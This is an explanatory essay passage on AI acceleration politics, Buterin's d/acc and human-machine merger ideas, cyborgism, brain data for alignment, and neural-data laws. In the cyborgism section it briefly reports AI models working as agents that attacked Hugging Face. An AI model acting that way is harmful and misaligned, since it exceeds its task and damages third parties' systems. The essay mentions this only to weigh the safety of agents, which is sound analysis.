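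Whether waiting is worthwhile also depends on a person's age. A woman of about 80 with a 6% chance of dying each year has only a 54% chance of living through a ten-year delay. She would be better off taking the 20% risk immediately, even if waiting removed it. Her 20-year-old granddaughter will almost certainly live through the delay, so she gains from it if the risk falls by even one percentage point. This may explain some of the impatience of people who hope that technology will let them live for centuries. *a simple model of agi deployment risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that a risk of a few per cent could be a reasonable gamble for humanity as a whole, but that people who care mainly about their own survival should accept more. This is worrying because those people may include the ones deciding when to build superintelligence.

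In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risk of disaster from AI depends on what developers and governments do, and isn't fixed like the odds in a roll of the dice. This is a fair criticism of any calculation that assumes a fixed 20% risk. It also applies to delay, since ten years in which companies improved their chips and neglected safety would leave r unchanged or raise it.

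### Have accelerationists influenced policy?

Marc Andreessen's money is the clearest connection between accelerationism and government. He endorsed e/acc in 2023, and in July 2024 he and his business partner, Ben Horowitz, announced their support for Trump, citing AI policy as one reason. That December Trump chose Sriram Krishnan, a partner at their firm, as a White House adviser on AI. In August 2025 the firm and OpenAI's Greg Brockman were among the backers of Leading the Future, a political fund set up with more than $100 million to oppose candidates who favour strict AI regulation.

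These facts show that a prominent supporter of e/acc has political influence and uses it against limits on AI, but not that e/acc is the reason. A venture capital firm with large investments in AI would probably oppose regulation even if Land and Verdon had never written anything. Donors also may not hold a fixed philosophy, since Brockman put his name to a proposal for limits on superintelligence fifteen months later.

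Trump's policies also resemble what effective accelerationists want. He revoked Biden's main order on AI safety in his first week back in office, and in 2025 his allies in Congress tried to stop states from regulating AI. The Senate rejected the idea by 99 votes to 1. But Trump usually explains his policy as a way to beat China and help American business, goals that governments had long before anyone called them accelerationist.

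In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) say that accelerationist ideology is influencing AI development. They describe what effective accelerationists believe, but they don't identify a law, investment or company decision that would have been different without those beliefs. Some engineers and investors have certainly read and liked the work of Land and Verdon. Showing that this changed what they built would take evidence such as letters, meeting minutes or testimony from people present when decisions were made.

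## What kind of AI would a merging of humans and machines call for?

People can merge only with AI that leaves them something to do. Translation software, for example, could extend a translator's abilities by suggesting phrases for her to accept, change or reject as she works. It could also take her place by sending finished translations straight to the customers who used to hire her. Advocates of merging therefore have to ask which kind of software companies will want to build.

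### Why companies may prefer to replace people

Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford, argued in a 2022 essay that companies build too much AI that replaces people. He called the problem the "Turing Trap", after Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by whether its conversation could pass for a person's. Brynjolfsson thinks engineers who aim to imitate people will mostly produce substitutes for them. He imagines an inventor in ancient Greece who automates every job of the time. The Greeks would have had plenty of leisure, but still only clay pots, simple tunics and incense to treat their illnesses. Most of the later improvement in living standards came from doing things nobody could do before.

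The trap is about power as well as wages. Workers can bargain because employers need them. If machines make them unnecessary, they lose their income and much of their ability to change the arrangement. Brynjolfsson thinks engineers, executives and governments lean too far towards replacing workers. Matching a human is a clear target for an engineer, and an executive finds it easier to put a machine into an existing job than to redesign the work. Governments often tax wages more heavily than income from capital.

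An employer could gain from the less productive choice. Suppose a translator earns $60,000 a year and produces work worth $80,000. An AI system that replaces her and one that extends her work each cost $20,000, and the second raises her output by half, to $120,000.

| | Replace her | Extend her |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the work | $80,000 | $120,000 |
| Cost of the AI system | $20,000 | $20,000 |
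| Her wages | $0 | $60,000 |
| What the employer keeps | $60,000 | $40,000 |

The employer earns $20,000 more by replacing her, although extending her abilities would produce $40,000 more for the two of them together. If she finds another job in which she produces more than $40,000 a year, replacing her is better for the economy as a whole, though she may still be worse off. Economies have usually worked this way. Brynjolfsson's argument is strongest if AI can do her next job too.

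Software that extends one person's abilities can also put another person out of work. If it lets one translator do the work of two and customers want no more translation than before, her colleague will have to leave. A government that wanted to protect employment would therefore need to do more than favour tools over substitutes.

### Buterin's defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the blockchain network Ethereum, has made the fullest case that accelerationists should choose a direction. He called his position d/acc in an essay published in November 2023, a month after Marc Andreessen's manifesto. The "d" can stand for defence, decentralisation, democracy or differential, the last meaning that some technologies should advance faster than others. The writer and physicist Nielsen (2023) describes the essay as combining ideas that people often think are in tension, in *Notes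 on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*.

Buterin sympathises with much of e/acc. He thinks delays to medicines and vaccines have caused many deaths, and he calls d/acc a more selective kind of e/acc. But he denies that the pursuit of profit alone will select the right technologies. The ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed to protect it, and he thinks solar panels became cheap because people worried about the climate for decades and paid for the research. In a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026), a podcast episode from Andreessen's firm, he and Guillaume Verdon debated whether anyone can or should steer AI.

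Buterin wants to speed up technologies that make it easier to defend people than to attack them. He has four kinds in mind:

- sturdier physical infrastructure, such as power and internet connections that survive a war
- protection from disease, including clean indoor air and vaccines that any modern hospital could make
- computer security and cryptography
- tools that help people judge what is true, such as notes on social media posts that readers with opposing politics both find helpful

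He argues that freedom is easier to keep where defence is easy. Switzerland's mountains helped its people stay independent without a powerful ruler. Where attack is easy, people look for a protector, who may never give up power. In the essay's sequel, *d/acc* (2025), he imagines a city facing a new virus in 2042. Pocket devices detect it in the air, filters slow its spread, and most people follow simple advice. The outbreak ends within two months without anyone having to order a lockdown.

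The usual objection is that the same technology can be used to defend and to attack. Some biologists make viruses more dangerous to learn how to stop them, and Buterin himself mentions such research as a possible source of Covid, whose origin remains disputed. He blames centralised control, because governments paid for the research, but the researchers' purpose was defensive. Software that finds security flaws likewise helps whoever uses it first. Buterin accepts that some technologies are hard to classify, but replies that unclear cases don't make a principle useless. He is right about air filters, which have no obvious use in an attack. His reply is less reassuring about AI and brain implants, the technologies that matter most for merging, because an implant that lets a woman express her thoughts in more detail could also help an interrogator.

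### Buterin's route to superintelligence

Buterin turned to merging because he disliked the other plans for superintelligence. One plan would give a single international body control of the most advanced AI. In nine informal Twitter polls, he asked whether people would rather let one group monopolise advanced AI for ten years or delay it by ten years for everyone. He varied the audience and the monopolist, and a majority chose delay each time. His followers are not a representative sample, but he is probably right that few people would trust anyone with that much power.

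The other plan is to have many competing AI systems, so that none becomes dominant. Buterin doubts that this balance would last. Ethereum's developers had to work hard to reduce the share of the network running one program from over 70% to under 45%. He thinks a balance between self-improving AI systems would be much harder to keep, and that even if it held, people might end up as the machines' pets.

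He therefore proposes a gradual merger in three stages. Developers would first build AI as a tool, such as a drawing program in which an artist and the software take turns improving a picture. They would then connect people and AI more closely through virtual reality, sensors that read muscle signals, and brain-computer interfaces. Eventually, superintelligence would be a tightly connected combination of people and machines. He thinks this is safer than independent AI because people would take part in each step of a decision and so have less reason to hand over the planning to AI. Unlike campaigns for a pause, which mostly ask engineers to stop, his proposal also gives them something to build.

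Buterin's own reasoning gives a reason to doubt this plan. He does not believe that unenhanced humans could keep giving orders to superintelligent machines, as the crew does in *Star Trek*, because a civilisation that let the machines decide would outperform one that didn't. A merged pair would face the same competition. He expects a superintelligence to think perhaps a thousand times as fast as a person. At that rate, one second of her thought would be like a 17-minute wait for the machine, however quickly the signal travelled between them. His later stages include improving the brain and uploading minds, which might remove the delay, but uploading would bring back the doubt about whether she had survived.

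Habit could also lead people to stop taking part. *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026) discusses the danger of relying too much on automated systems and the need to keep learning and thinking for oneself.

The criticism Buterin took most seriously came from people who work on AI safety. They accepted that d/acc might work over fifty years, but thought human-level AI could be three years away and superintelligence another three. In *d/acc* he proposed two policies in response. The first is to make people legally liable for harm their AI causes, starting with users. He hopes this would encourage companies to build "mecha suits for the human mind", machines that strengthen a person's thinking, rather than independent AI. Because many users could not pay for a catastrophe, he would also consider liability for developers, for companies that offer AI as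 a service, and even for the owners of equipment that an AI takes over. That last rule would give every company a reason to secure its computers.

Buterin's second policy, for use only if liability seemed too weak, is a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. To keep running, every industrial AI chip would need a new digital signature each week from each of three international bodies. The signatures would work for all such chips or none, so officials could not switch off one company's chips and spare another's. This is a clever answer to the fear that a pause would become a political weapon. But Merge Labs expects its devices to take decades, so a two-year pause would end long before Buterin's second stage was complete.

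User liability also becomes harder to apply as a merger gets closer. Buterin puts responsibility on users because they decide what their AI does. If an implant suggested an action and its owner could not tell the suggestion from her own idea, a court would struggle to say who had decided.

### Cyborgism and AI agents

In February 2023 Nicholas Kees and a pseudonymous researcher called janus proposed "cyborgism", a way for AI alignment researchers to merge with machines without an implant. A researcher writes the start of an argument, and a language model produces several ways to continue it. She picks the most promising, edits it and asks for more, or goes back and tries another branch. Loom, a program janus had already built, supports this way of working. The model produces ideas much faster than she could, but she sets the purpose and judges the results.

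Small choices can give a user a great deal of control over what a model writes. If she chooses among eight continuations 20 times, she has selected one of 8²⁰ (about a quintillion) possible paths. This helps only if she can recognise a good continuation, which is harder when the model writes persuasive nonsense.

Kees and janus preferred base models, which have been trained to predict text but not yet to act as assistants. They thought assistant training made a model's ideas less varied. They also did not want the model to become an agent, a system that pursues a goal through many steps by itself. An agent could leave the researcher with little to do, and it might pursue the wrong goal. They recognised that their method could speed up dangerous AI research as well as alignment research.

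AI companies have since moved toward autonomous agents, and nobody could guide the thousands now working inside Anthropic by choosing each paragraph they write. Cyborgism now looks slow for any task that an agent can finish and a person can easily check. It may still suit early research, when someone is deciding which question to ask and has no finished result to check.

The spread of agents has not refuted the safety argument for cyborgism. The models that attacked Hugging Face were working as agents on a task, and a model that only suggests the next paragraph has far fewer chances to do such a thing. But a researcher who avoids agents does not stop others from using them. Cyborgism could protect the world from agents only if it helped researchers solve alignment in time, or if governments limited the alternatives.

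### Could brain data make AI safer?

Closer connections between humans and computers would also produce a new kind of data, which some researchers hope could teach AI what people mean and value. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) reviews eight ways neuroscience might help, from detailed simulations of the brain to working out what the brain rewards as it learns. The proposal closest to merging is to fine-tune AI on brain data, by training an existing model further on recordings of brain activity.

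Researchers could show the same pictures to people and to an AI system, and compare which pictures each treats as similar. In a simple version, they would then train the system to minimise

task error + λ × mismatch with the brain

where λ sets how much the second term counts. Suppose a system has learned to recognise wolves by the snow behind them. It may give the right answer on most photographs and fail on a wolf in a car park. If people's brains treat the two wolves as similar, the second term would push the system to do so too. Brain data might therefore show how a person reaches an answer, which the answer alone doesn't reveal.

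Some evidence supports the modest version of this idea. In 2019 Zhe Li and colleagues recorded the responses of thousands of neurons in mice looking at pictures, and used the recordings to train an image-recognition system. The system was less affected by noise and by images altered to fool it. Mineault and colleagues also credit neuroscience with some of the methods researchers use to look inside AI systems. But they describe many of the proposals as still "in embryonic form", and the mouse study tested image recognition, which is very different from caring about human welfare.

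In his October 2026 manifesto, Pugnet distinguishes "alignment-by-control", which restricts AI from outside, from "alignment-by-integration", which connects it directly to human intentions and values. He expects control to work for a few years but thinks only integration will last. He thinks brain interfaces could provide a faster connection, a blueprint for aligned AI and a source of training data. AI would then learn values directly from the brain instead of inferring them from what people write and do. He uses "Phase Lock Window" for the short period in which people can still set the terms.

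Dean Ball suggested in Hyperdimensional that a closer connection between people and AI could let AI use tacit knowledge, which people have but can't put into words. An experienced nurse may sense that a patient is getting worse before she can explain why, and a recording of her brain might contain a clue that her notes leave out. This is a reasonable hope, though nobody has yet extracted such knowledge in a form that another system could use.

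There is also very little brain data so far. The 50,000 hours of recordings behind Neuralink's recent software contain about 1.8 billion bits of deliberate action, at Zheng and Meister's rate of 10 bits a second. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, which is about 33,000 times as much information at 4 bits a token. The comparison is unfair to Pugnet in one respect, because a recording may contain useful information that never shows in a person's behaviour. But Neuralink's electrodes mostly record attempts to move, and nobody knows how much they could reveal about anyone's values.

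Better recordings would not show which signals a system should follow. A man trying to quit smoking wants a cigarette and also wants not to want one, and a system that followed the stronger signal might buy him cigarettes. People also disagree, and some enjoy cruelty. Mineault and colleagues accept that copying the human mind would copy its faults, so they recommend copying only selected features, such as the capacity for cooperation. Someone has to choose those features, so integration still depends on the kind of outside control that Pugnet expects it to replace.

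### Who would control the merger?

Emma Gordon and Seth include inequality, privacy and autonomy among the problems that enhancement implants would raise. Buterin acknowledges that merging could give powerful people a further advantage, but replies that ChatGPT already divides those who can use it from those who can't. This comparison understates the problem, because someone who first tries a chatbot next year can catch up fairly quickly, while someone who can't afford brain surgery may never catch up if employers have already hired people with implants.

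Employers could control how people use the devices as well as who needs one. Some companies already have heavy machinery operators wear headbands that detect tiredness from brain activity. A tired crane driver is dangerous, so this may save lives. But her manager might also be able to use the headband to see when she is bored, and if she needs the job, she may not feel able to refuse to wear it.

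People would find it harder to escape dependence on a manufacturer if its device were implanted in their bodies. Second Sight, an American company, made a retinal implant that gave some sight to more than 350 blind people. In 2020 it ran into financial trouble and stopped supporting the device, leaving some users with an implant that nobody would repair. Someone whose phone fails can buy another brand the same day, but a patient whose implant fails would need another operation, if a replacement existed.

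Ball argues for strong property rights over the tools people think with, and Buterin wants a security-focused open-source movement to lead the work on brain interfaces. Open code would let outsiders look for hidden functions and might let another company take over repairs, but someone would still have to pay for the repairs. Owning an implant also gives people little control if it depends on a company's servers. Srnicek's proposals for public ownership face the same difficulty.

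A device that writes to the brain could also change what its owner wants. In 2014 Mariska Mantione and colleagues described a Dutch man who had never been a serious music fan but developed a passion for Johnny Cash after receiving deep brain stimulation for obsessive-compulsive disorder. When the batteries ran down, he went back to his old favourites. Nobody had intended this, and it did him no harm. But a company that learned to produce such effects on purpose could sell them to advertisers, and a customer might have no way to tell that her new taste came from the device.

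These risks favour a device that only reads from the brain, wherever that is enough, over one that also writes to it. They favour software that runs on the owner's equipment, which gives the manufacturer less power than software that runs in a data centre. A merger also calls for AI that marks its suggestions as suggestions, so that a person can tell which thoughts began with her. This conflicts with the hope of a seamless connection, because a suggestion that feels exactly like her own idea is the hardest to question.

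### Laws on neural data

Chile was the first country to put such protection in its constitution. A 2021 amendment requires the law to protect brain activity and information taken from it. In 2023 the Chilean Supreme Court ordered Emotiv, an American company that sells headsets for recording brain signals, to delete the data it held on Guido Girardi. Girardi, a former senator, had promoted the amendment and then bought a headset.

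In the United States, Colorado and California added neural data to their privacy laws in 2024, and Montana and Connecticut followed in 2025. Colorado's law covers neural data that a company uses, or intends to use, to identify someone, so it may not cover data from a headset that only estimates its wearer's mood. California's law covers signals from nerves throughout the body, while Connecticut's covers only those from the brain and spinal cord. Data from a wristband that reads nerve signals in the arm could therefore be protected in California but not in Connecticut.

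In September 2025, three Democratic senators introduced the MIND Act, a federal bill that would, as a first step, direct the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, to study how the country should regulate neural data. That November, UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on neurotechnology that warns against using it to monitor employees' productivity and advises against non-medical use by children. The recommendation is not binding, so its effect depends on what governments do with it.

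Anna Wexler, who studies the ethics of neurotechnology at the University of Pennsylvania, doubts, with good reason, that neural data needs its own rules. The searches, messages and movements recorded by a woman's phone may reveal more about her mood, health and politics than a cheap headset can. California's definition of neural data excludes anything a company infers from such phone data. If two companies correctly conclude that she is depressed, one from her brain signals and the other from her typing, she has the same reason to object to both. A general law about sensitive conclusions would protect her better than one based on where the data came from.

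Inner speech is the best case for a special rule, because an implant might pick up words that a person has decided not to say. Ball asks what warrants and subpoenas should mean once such records exist. A court that can demand a diary might also be able to demand a recording of what the diarist chose not to write down. This is a good reason for strict limits on implants that can decode silent speech, but not for equally strict limits on every headband that detects tiredness.

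The American state laws would also do little about a device that changed its owner's wishes. As privacy laws, they mainly regulate the information companies collect about people, and a manufacturer could alter someone's taste in music without collecting anything new.
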